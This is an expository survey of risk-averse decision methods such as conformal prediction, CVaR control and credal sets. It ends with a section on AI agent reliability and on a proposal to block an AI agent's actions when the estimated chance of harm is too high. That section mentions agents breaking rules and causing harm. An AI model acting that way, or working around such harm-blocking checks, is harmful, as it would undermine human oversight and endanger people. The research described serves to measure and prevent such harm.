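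Wang and Dobriban also work out which sets are best for this goal. As in Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), a single price β divides the permitted misses between cases. The difference is that the size of the loss after a miss now counts. An action with miss probability m has the score

(1 − m) × (its VaR at level m) + m × (its largest possible loss).

On a 2% day, proceeding with m set to 2% has a score of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which equals its expected loss. The method can therefore reproduce the risk-neutral comparison when there are two outcomes and the forecast is accurate. With more outcomes, the score can be well above the expected loss because the method treats every miss as if it caused the largest loss.

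Their algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), calculates these scores from any model's forecasts and adjusts β on past cases, as RAC does, so its sets have the same guarantee. It then applies the worst-case formula to the resulting set.

### Tests with costlier mistakes

Wang and Dobriban repeated the chest X-ray experiment over 20 random splits of the data. They counted a critical mistake whenever a sick patient received the worst possible action for their condition. With the original losses, ROCP made fewer critical mistakes than RAC, but its average loss was slightly higher.

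They then multiplied the losses from serious mistakes by ten, so the loss from taking no action for a patient with COVID-19 went from 10 to 100. RAC's average loss now rose sharply at larger values of α. ROCP's average loss stayed close to that of best response, and ROCP made almost no critical mistakes.

The loss table explains much of this. When the set contains only "normal", taking no action scores 100 × α and ordering more tests scores 6, so once α exceeds 6%, the formula favours tests for every patient, whatever the set. With the original losses, it would not switch patients whose set is "normal" to tests until α reached 60%. At high α, ROCP avoids critical mistakes because it no longer leaves anyone without care. Once the loss table reflected how bad the mistakes were, a risk-neutral doctor who best responded to recalibrated forecasts had about as low an average loss as ROCP.

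A second experiment used photographs taken from cars. An image detector estimated whether there was an obstacle close ahead, to the left or to the right, and the car could continue, stop, or steer to either side. The loss was 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping on a clear road, 2 for stopping on a blocked one, and 3 for steering, or 5 if steering was unnecessary. For ordinary conformal sets, the new formula gave lower average losses than the worst-case rule once α reached 3%.

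Suppose the set contains "clear road" and "blocked ahead", with both sides free in each case. Steering left then loses at most 5 and stopping loses at most 6, so steering left is better under the worst-case rule. But if there is a car on the left after all, steering left can lose 65. With α at 5%, steering left scores 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 8, so stopping is better under the new formula. The same is true for any α above about 1.7%.

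### Controlling CVaR with data

Someone who cares about the average loss in the worst cases can control that average, called CVaR, directly. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, Farzaneh and Simeone show how to do this with an imperfect model and n past cases. The user chooses the CVaR level α, a target ε and a permitted chance δ that the guarantee is wrong.

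1. List K candidate values for the reserve t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.
2. For each t and each past case, use the model's forecast to find the action with the smallest expected penalty, where the penalty is max(L − t, 0)/α.
3. Calculate the penalty that this action would have incurred given the actual outcome, and average over the n cases.
4. Calculate the upper bound

t + average penalty + B × √( log(K/δ) / (2n) ),

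where B is the largest possible penalty.

5. Choose the t with the smallest bound. If that bound is at most ε, adopt the policy that goes with it.

CVaR is the minimum of t plus the expected penalty over all reserves t, so any t the user picks gives a value at least as large as the CVaR. The last term in the bound allows for sampling error. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. Splitting δ among the K candidates makes all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If the procedure finds a policy, the user can say with confidence 1 − δ that its CVaR over all cases is at most ε. The forecasts need not be calibrated, but if they are poor, the procedure may not find a policy that passes.

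Farzaneh and Simeone first compared the CVaR and VaR goals on a simulated antenna that aims a beam at a user. The estimated direction is off by 3 degrees to one side or the other. With α at 30%, both policies aimed near the middle while the more likely error had a probability below 70%. When that probability reached 70%, the CVaR policy shifted gradually, but the VaR policy switched abruptly to correcting for that error alone, because it could ignore the other 30% of cases.

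In a more realistic simulation of Munich, the loss was the share of the connection's capacity that the antenna failed to use. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.25 at the 20% level, with 95% confidence. With 12,000 past cases, CVaR exceeded the target in 53.4% of 500 trials under RAC and in none under the new method. RAC is not designed to control CVaR, so this result does not violate its guarantee. The trials redrew only the test cases, not the past cases, so they do not directly measure how often the 95% guarantee fails.

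The safety margin is large. In the Munich test, losses lay between 0 and 1, so the largest penalty was 1/0.2 = 5. With 30 candidate reserves, the last term of the bound is about 0.08, or a third of the target. At the plant, the largest penalty is 1,000/0.05 = 20,000. Even with one candidate reserve, the operator would need about 60,000 days of records to reduce the margin to 100.

Earlier methods control the CVaR of prediction sets. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) does so for exchangeable cases if the loss only rises or only falls as the user increases a setting. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) added a high-probability guarantee, and its method consistently met its targets in image segmentation tests.

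When future cases may not resemble past ones, a controller can adjust its caution as losses arrive. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adds the reserve and the penalty after each loss. It becomes more cautious if the total is above the target and less cautious if it is below. A separate rule updates the reserve. For bounded losses, the CVaR of the realised losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T after T rounds, even if an opponent chooses the loss functions. The comparable excess for average loss shrinks faster, like 1/T. With α at 5%, the bounds in the proof give a constant of about 114 times the range of losses, which still allows an excess of 11% of that range after a million rounds.

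### CVaR as a worst case over distributions

CVaR is also the answer to a worst-case question. Suppose an opponent can replace the forecast p with another distribution q, but cannot multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. Then

CVaR = the largest expected loss under q, over all q with q(y) ≤ p(y)/α for every outcome y.

The opponent does the most harm by raising the probability of the worst outcome as far as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This puts all the probability on the worst fraction α of cases, so the expected loss is the average loss in those cases. On the 2% day with α at 5%, the opponent can raise the chance of failure to 2%/0.05 = 40%. The expected loss from proceeding is then 400, the same as the CVaR of proceeding.

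Statisticians call a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set; convexity means that it includes every mixture of its members. The credal set behind CVaR represents the decision maker's aversion to bad outcomes, not doubt about the forecast. If the forecast gives an event zero probability, the opponent cannot raise that probability, so CVaR offers no protection against a danger the forecaster has overlooked.

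A different credal set can represent such doubt. Simeone starts from the observed frequencies in n similar cases and includes every distribution within a distance r of them, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With k possible outcomes, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if

r = √( (k × log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With the same confidence, the action's true expected loss is then at most the largest expected loss over the set. When n is large, an estimate based only on the observed frequencies would be too low about half the time.

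This general-purpose set is very cautious about rare events. At the plant, proceeding has a lower expected loss than halting only if the chance of failure is below 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is this low, the operator needs nearly 88,000 days without a failure using the formula for r, but only about 600 using the direct calculation for a record with no failures. Simeone notes that measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead gives the least cautious sets of this kind when there is plenty of data.

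### Aversion to risk and aversion to unknown probabilities

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, combine the two kinds of caution. They keep every distribution that explains the data at least c times as well as the best-fitting one, where c is between 0 and 1. For a given reserve v, the decision maker chooses the action that minimises

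the largest value, over all plausible distributions, of the expected value of max(L − v, 0).

The same v applies to every case. For predictions, Löhr and colleagues choose it using past cases that they did not use for training.

The CVaR level α controls aversion to risk, and c controls aversion to not knowing the probabilities. With α at 100% and c at 1, the decision maker trusts the best estimate and minimises expected loss. Lowering only α makes them minimise ordinary CVaR instead. If only c is lowered, they minimise the largest plausible expected loss but don't otherwise mind risk.

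The table compares the risk-neutral and risk-averse attitudes at the plant, with c = 0.15 and α = 5%. After n days without a failure, the best estimate of the chance of failure is 0, and the largest plausible chance is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.15. Halting costs 5 throughout.

| What the operator knows | Expected loss, best estimate | CVaR, best estimate | Largest plausible expected loss | Largest plausible CVaR |
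|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of failure is exactly 0.3% | 3 | 60 | 3 | 60 |
| No failures in 200 days | 0 | 0 | 9.4 | 189 |
| No failures in 1,000 days | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 38 |

When the operator knows the chance of failure is 0.3%, risk aversion alone is enough to make them halt. After 200 days without a failure, doubt about that chance is enough on its own. After 1,000 days, the operator halts only if both are present. More data reduces the doubt but not the risk aversion.

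Löhr and colleagues tested this difference in a simulated driving task. A short route passes through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. Loss is measured as the shortfall from the reward for arriving. The short route loses 19.6 on average, and a detour always loses 26. Each planner had between 1 and 50 observations of each hazardous cell. The risk-neutral planner almost always took the short route. A planner that minimised CVaR under the best estimate also took it if the data contained no crashes, because its estimate then had no tail of losses to avoid. The planner with both kinds of caution never crashed.

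Decision makers should apply caution when choosing an action, not when forecasting probabilities. Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, announcing the true probabilities does not minimise the CVaR of a forecaster's score if some outcomes give scores above the reserve and others do not. Suppose the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, and only the part of the logarithmic score above 0.5 counts. The best announcement is then about 61% and 39%. Lowering the likely outcome's probability this far adds no penalty, because its score still doesn't exceed 0.5, and it reduces the score if the unlikely outcome happens. Someone who trains a model this way and then treats its output as calibrated would make decisions with distorted probabilities.

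### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Critics of worst-case rules say the rules are too cautious and depend on the largest loss anyone thinks to list. Suppose the forecast gives a 0.1% chance of an ordinary failure with a loss of 1,000, and someone adds a one-in-a-billion chance of an explosion with a loss of 1,000,000. The table shows how this addition changes the assessment of proceeding, while the loss from halting stays at 5. The last row uses a record of 1,000 days without an incident instead of the forecast.

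| Measure | Without the explosion | With the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1.001 |
| CVaR at 5% | 20 | 20.02 |
| Wang and Dobriban's formula, set "works", α = 5% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Largest plausible expected loss, c = 0.15 | 1.9 | 1,895 |

Lowering α does not fix Wang and Dobriban's formula. A set that misses less than 0.1% of the time must include ordinary failures, so it contains an outcome in which proceeding loses 1,000. When the explosion is on the list, the operator halts at every α, although the expected loss of proceeding is only about 1.

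Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) acknowledge in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* that the worst-case value can be too cautious. For decisions made in sequence, they use past outcomes to correct the predicted probability of each outcome outside the set. They also run a second version that ranks the candidate actions by ordinary expected loss, and they give more weight to whichever version has done better. If outcomes arrive immediately, the total expected loss after T rounds exceeds that of the better version by at most about √T, ignoring constants. On four data streams, including electricity prices, the method had a lower average loss than every method they compared it with, including best response.

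Trusting a wrong forecast can also make a town too cautious. Suppose a storm barrier costs 0.10 to deploy and prevents damage of 1. A risk-neutral town deploys it when the forecast is 15%. If the true chance of a storm is 5%, the town spends 0.10 to avoid an average loss of 0.05.

Listing the explosion barely changes CVaR, because CVaR multiplies the explosion's probability by at most 20. But this depends on the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody could check. The largest listed loss matters again when the operator tries to certify CVaR from data, because the safety margin is proportional to that loss. Listing the explosion therefore makes the margin 1,000 times as large.

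Decisions based on credal sets built from data become less cautious as evidence accumulates, but slowly when the listed loss is huge. The plant would have to run for about 380,000 days without an incident before the largest plausible expected loss fell below 5. Uncertainty can even count against a safe option. In the driving task, Löhr and colleagues recorded 1,000 safe visits to each ordinary cell, yet the largest plausible chance of a crash on the detour was still 4.6%. With far fewer visits, the planner might have rejected the detour.

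The paper's medical simulation shows how much the choice of credal set matters. A doctor can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The loss is 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis and 8 for admitting a healthy person. The training data contained only about six cases of an unusual form of sepsis. A risk-neutral doctor using the model's best estimates had a CVaR of 10.2 and an average loss of 1.63. The combined method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the average loss to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the best estimates, or to a credal set from an earlier method, also reduced the CVaR, but with roughly three times the average loss, because the doctor admitted nearly everyone.

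The risk-neutral doctor's CVaR fell to 7.4 when there were 30 cases of the unusual form instead of six. The earlier credal set then did slightly better than the new one, with a CVaR of 6.36 compared with 6.49. Löhr and colleagues' sets adapt to the amount of nearby data, but they do not yet have the kind of formal guarantee that conformal prediction has.

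## What can these guarantees certify when safety is at stake?

None of the guarantees described so far limits the loss on any particular day. Each concerns an average or a frequency over many cases, and each depends on conditions that someone has to check separately. The table compares the four main ones:

| Guarantee | What it promises | Cases it averages over | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
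| Full calibration | The loss calculated for any policy based on the forecast is right on average | All cases with the same forecast | The outcomes after each forecast are as frequent as in past records, which must include outcomes for every forecast; losses depend only on the action and the outcome |
| Decision calibration | The loss calculated for the user's own decisions is right on average | All cases in which the forecasts lead to the same action | The same, and a stable mix of forecasts behind each action; the forecaster must know the user's loss function, or a class that contains it |
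| Coverage by prediction sets | Losses exceed their stated limits in at most a share α of cases | All cases, and all the past records the user might have had | Past and future cases are exchangeable; past outcomes are on record; the user knows the loss function, which turns a set into a limit |
| CVaR control | The average loss in the worst fraction α of cases is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | The worst cases among all cases | Past and future cases are independent draws from one distribution; past outcomes are on record; the user knows the loss function and its largest value |

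Only CVaR control directly limits how bad the worst cases are. It also limits how often a large loss can happen. If losses are never negative and CVaR at 5% is at most 40, a loss of 100 can occur in at most 0.05 × 40/100 = 2% of cases. Any more would push the average of the worst 5% above 40.

### A dangerous group inside a safe average

Suppose the plant's "2%" days are of two kinds. On nine in ten of them the plant cannot fail, and on the others it has a 20% chance of failing. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so the forecast is calibrated. The table shows the risk of proceeding when a failure costs 100:

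| Risk of proceeding | All "2%" days | Safe days (90%) | Bad days (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Chance that the set "works" is wrong | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 40 | 0 | 100 |

A risk-neutral operator who sees only the forecast proceeds on all these days, although proceeding on the bad days costs 20 on average and halting costs 5. If the operator could identify the bad days and halt on them, the average loss on "2%" days would fall from 2 to 0.5. Even an operator who promises a CVaR of at most 40 over all "2%" days can keep that promise while running the plant on the bad ones. If the bad days are the ones when the night crew works, that crew bears all the risk, and the probability it faces is ten times the stated one.

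### Why no method can protect every single case

One might instead require the prediction set to contain the true outcome with probability 95% on every kind of day, however finely the records describe the days. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that no useful method can do this without assumptions. Suppose the records describe each day by its exact temperature, so that no two days match. If a method keeps this promise for every possible distribution, then for every temperature x and every outcome y,

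P(the set for x contains y) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the past records that the method might have used. The reason is that the records cannot rule out a danger confined to a very narrow range of temperatures:

1. Choose any temperature x, and imagine a second plant that is identical to the first except that it always fails within a tiny range around x.
2. If the range is narrow enough, the past records almost certainly contain no day within it. The two plants then have the same records, and the method produces the same set for both.
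3. At the second plant, the set for x must contain "fails" with probability at least 95%. The same must therefore be true at the first plant, even if it never fails.

A method could meet the 95% coverage guarantee without using any data, by including every possible outcome in its prediction set 95% of the time and none otherwise. An operator who applied the worst-case rule to these sets would halt the plant on at least 95% of days, however safe it was.

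Forecasts of averages have the same problem. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and the median in each case. One way to avoid the problem is to assume that risk changes smoothly with temperature, so that days at 20.1 degrees are informative about days at 20.2. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, look for guarantees between these two extremes that need no such assumptions. A simple one is a stricter overall limit. The bad days make up 8% of all days, so if the sets miss on at most 0.4% of all days, they can miss on at most 5% of the bad ones. This works even if nobody knows which days are bad, but an operator who treats all "2%" days alike would have to halt every day, because proceeding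 on those days would mean missing on 1.6% of all days.

If the records do show which days are bad, the operator can calibrate the sets separately for each group. The sets for the bad days would then include "fails", and the operator would halt on those days only. But each group needs enough past cases of its own, and collecting 99 bad days would take about 1,240 days.

### Guarantees for each action

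An operator may not know which groups matter, but does know which action they took. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed that the stated limit should hold often enough among the cases in which the user takes each action:

P(loss ≤ stated limit, given that the action is a) ≥ 1 − α, for every action a.

They argue that a guarantee over all cases can mislead because safe decisions can offset dangerous ones. For example, the earlier plan of halting on "2%" days and proceeding on "20%" days misses on only 4% of all days but on 20% of the days the plant runs. The new condition rules out this plan when α is 5%. When α is 6%, it still allows the operator to run the plant every day, because the new and old conditions are the same when only one action is used. The new condition also does not identify the bad days among the "2%" days.

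Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) uses the same penalty for a miss in every case. Their algorithm extends it by giving each action its own penalty. This is difficult because the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine which cases each guarantee covers. The best sets still give a valid policy, but another valid policy may have lower limits, which cannot happen with an overall guarantee. The theorem holds for any model and a finite number of actions if past and future cases are exchangeable.

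Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same chest X-rays as before, with α at 5%:

| Result | RAC | With a guarantee for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get no care | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients sent for more tests | 68.4% | 91.3% |
| Critical errors, as a share of all patients | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Average number of conditions in the set | 3.25 | 3.37 |

The critical errors appear to be cases where ill patients got no care. If so, about 13% of the patients whom RAC left without care were ill, even though its overall miss rate was below 5%. The new algorithm reduced that share to about 7%. This is still above the permitted 5%, but the group had only about 200 patients, so the excess could be due to chance.

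Zhu and colleagues cite the small increase in set size as evidence that the algorithm is not too cautious. But the decisions changed much more, with the share of patients sent for more tests rising from 68% to 91%. Ordinary conformal sets with a simple score had already produced a similar split of decisions, though without the guarantee. On film ratings, the new algorithm kept misses within the limit for both actions, and its average utility was within 5% of RAC's.

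### Halting hides the outcome

Checking any of these guarantees requires knowing how past cases turned out, but when the plant is idle, nobody sees whether it would have failed. An operator who always halts after a 20% forecast would never discover that the true chance was only 1%. Estimating the risk only from days when the plant ran can be worse. The plant failed on 2% of those days, and an operator who assumed that this rate applied every day would start running it on the "20%" days as well.

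Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions select which outcomes become known. Banks face it when they learn about repayment only from the people they lend to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how retraining only on accepted cases can go wrong. In one example, every accepted case has a good outcome, so the model that best fits the data is the available one that assigns the highest probability to a good outcome.

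One remedy is to try the rejected action occasionally. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) uses importance sampling to keep forecasts calibrated within groups even when some outcomes stay hidden. Importance sampling gives more weight to outcomes that were less likely to be seen. The plant operator could run the plant on a random one in 20 of the days when they would normally halt, and count each of those outcomes 20 times. At the original costs, this would add 0.15 a day to the average loss. If a failure cost 100,000, it would add about 200 a day, or 40 times the cost of halting.

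Without such trials, even unlimited records can leave CVaR uncertain. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, calculates the range of values that remain possible. The user chooses a number Γ, which is the largest factor by which the odds of an outcome may differ between hidden and observed cases of the same kind. If the outcome has frequency p among the observed cases, its frequency among the hidden ones lies between

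p / (p + Γ × (1 − p)) and Γ × p / (1 − p + Γ × p).

Mansouri proves that CVaR can take any value between the two endpoints that follow from this range, and no others.

Suppose an inspector knows only that the plant ran on 80% of days and failed on 2% of those. With Γ = 2, it would have failed on between 1.0% and 3.9% of the idle days, and the CVaR at 5% of running it every day is between 36 and 48. But if the true failure rate on idle days is 20%, the CVaR is 100. The range of failure rates includes 20% only if Γ is at least 12.25, and the inspector has no basis in the records for choosing a value that large. Knowing the forecasts would not help either, because the method needs observed outcomes for every kind of case, and there are none for days with a forecast of 20%.

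In Mansouri's simulations, where losses lie between 0 and 1, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 cases narrowed the average range from 0.614 to 0.147. Hidden outcomes alone accounted for a range of 0.095, which more data of the same kind could not reduce.

Hidden outcomes can also change which model looks safest. Mansouri compared three loan-default prediction models by their CVaR over the worst 5% of prediction errors. The data covered 390,644 loan applications from 2012, but only 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. The model with the lowest CVaR among those loans had the highest estimated CVaR among all applicants. For that estimate, Mansouri assumed Γ = 1 and had to extrapolate to 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, none of whom had received a loan.

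Revealing a few well-chosen outcomes can remove much of the uncertainty. Mansouri hid some known repayments and revealed about 16% of them, starting with those that could change the tail most. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty for a fixed model and reserve, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. An inspector who can examine an idle plant on only a few days should therefore choose the days when a hidden failure would change the estimate most.

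### When the action changes the outcome

A patient's outcome may depend on the treatment, but we only see the outcome of the treatment given. A doctor could use a separate prediction set for each treatment, each containing the outcome for 95% of patients. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* explains why the 95% guarantee may not hold for the treatment the doctor chooses. Suppose the set for treatment A is too optimistic for 5% of patients, and the set for treatment B is too optimistic for a different 5%. The worst-case rule favours whichever treatment looks better, so it may choose A for the first group and B for the second. Then 10% of patients have an outcome worse than any in the set for their treatment.

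The paper therefore requires that, in at least 1 − α of cases, the set for the chosen action contain the outcome that follows. Its method first fixes a policy, then calibrates the sets on past cases in which the action taken was the one the policy recommends, giving more weight to cases where that action was unlikely.

The method works best when past actions were random. The paper used data on 64,000 customers from an experiment in which a retailer emailed a random two-thirds of them. A customer counted 1.5 times if the policy recommended an email and they had received one, and three times if it recommended none and they had received none. The sets contained the outcome about as often as intended, and their limits were better on average than those of RAC, which ignored the effect of the email. A plant operator who has always halted on "20%" days can't use this method to evaluate proceeding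 on them, because there are no past cases of proceeding on those days to reweight.

Harm is even harder to measure because it depends on two outcomes for the same person. A treatment harms someone who does badly with it but would have done well without it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) instead uses an upper bound on harm. It counts every treated person who does badly as harmed, and every untreated person who does well as someone the treatment would have harmed. In simulations, the method kept the harm rate below its limit of 10%.

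### When conditions change

Simeone distinguishes two ways conditions can change. The outcomes may change, as when the plant wears out and fails more often. Or the evidence may change, as when a faulty sensor leads to a forecast of 2% on days that used to get 20%. In either case, the user can prepare for the worst distribution within some distance of the old one. On a day with a 2% forecast, for example, the operator should halt if the true chance of failure might be more than three percentage points higher than the forecast. But the user cannot learn from past data how large a change to allow for.

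A forecast can stop being calibrated when the mix of hidden groups changes, even if the risk in each group stays the same. Suppose bad days increase from one in ten of the "2%" days to three in ten. The plant now fails on 6% of "2%" days, so proceeding has an expected loss of 6 and a 5% CVaR of 100. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds of day apart would still be calibrated. Checking the coverage of prediction sets might not reveal the problem. If the sets contain only "works" on "2%" days and both outcomes on the rest, they now miss the actual outcome on 4.8% of all days, still within a permitted 5%.

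Methods that learn as they go do not need the future to resemble the past, but their guarantees concern long-run totals. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, design forecasts for users who must stay within limits. Each user drops an action as soon as it breaks a limit, so someone with ten actions can break the limits at most ten times, however long the sequence is. This is a strong guarantee for a daily spending limit, but it does not prevent a first explosion at a chemical plant, because the operator stops running the plant only after one has happened. Users can also ask for guarantees on particular kinds of day, such as hot days, though the bound on total breaches grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

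### A disaster that ends the sequence

A low average loss over many days is not much comfort if a disaster on the first day prevents the rest. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees about regret assume that people can recover from every mistake. They study a learner who wants to avoid a catastrophe and can ask a mentor what to do. If m₁ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round 1, m₂ the chance in round 2 if all has gone well so far, and so on, the chance of avoiding it throughout is

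m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T.

Suppose the learner's mistakes add 1% to the risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 days. The added risks sum to 100, the square root of the number of days, and total regret of that size would count as success in ordinary online learning. Yet the chance of surviving all 10,000 days is at most 0.99^10,000, or less than one in 10^43. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets the much stricter goal of making total regret, not just average regret, approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

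Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that the learner could learn it if mistakes were harmless, the learner can act alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help then approach zero.

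### Predictability and safety in AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between predictable and safe behaviour in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. It measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate separately from how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does. It leaves safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Among the 15 models tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the recent ones were better calibrated, but on one of the two benchmarks they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Severe violations were rare in the customer-service benchmark, but 26 tasks with five runs each are far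 too few to measure a risk of one in a thousand.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose blocking an AI system's action if a cautious estimate of the action's chance of causing harm is too high. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory of the world that is still plausible given the data. They prove that, with high probability, the estimate is never below the true chance, as long as the true theory is among those considered and the test for plausibility is lenient enough. They tested the rule in a simulated game of up to 25 rounds, in which an unusually high reward set off an explosion. The most cautious settings prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. When the rule allowed any action with a chance of harm up to 10%, explosions were common even if the rule used the true probabilities, because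 a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.
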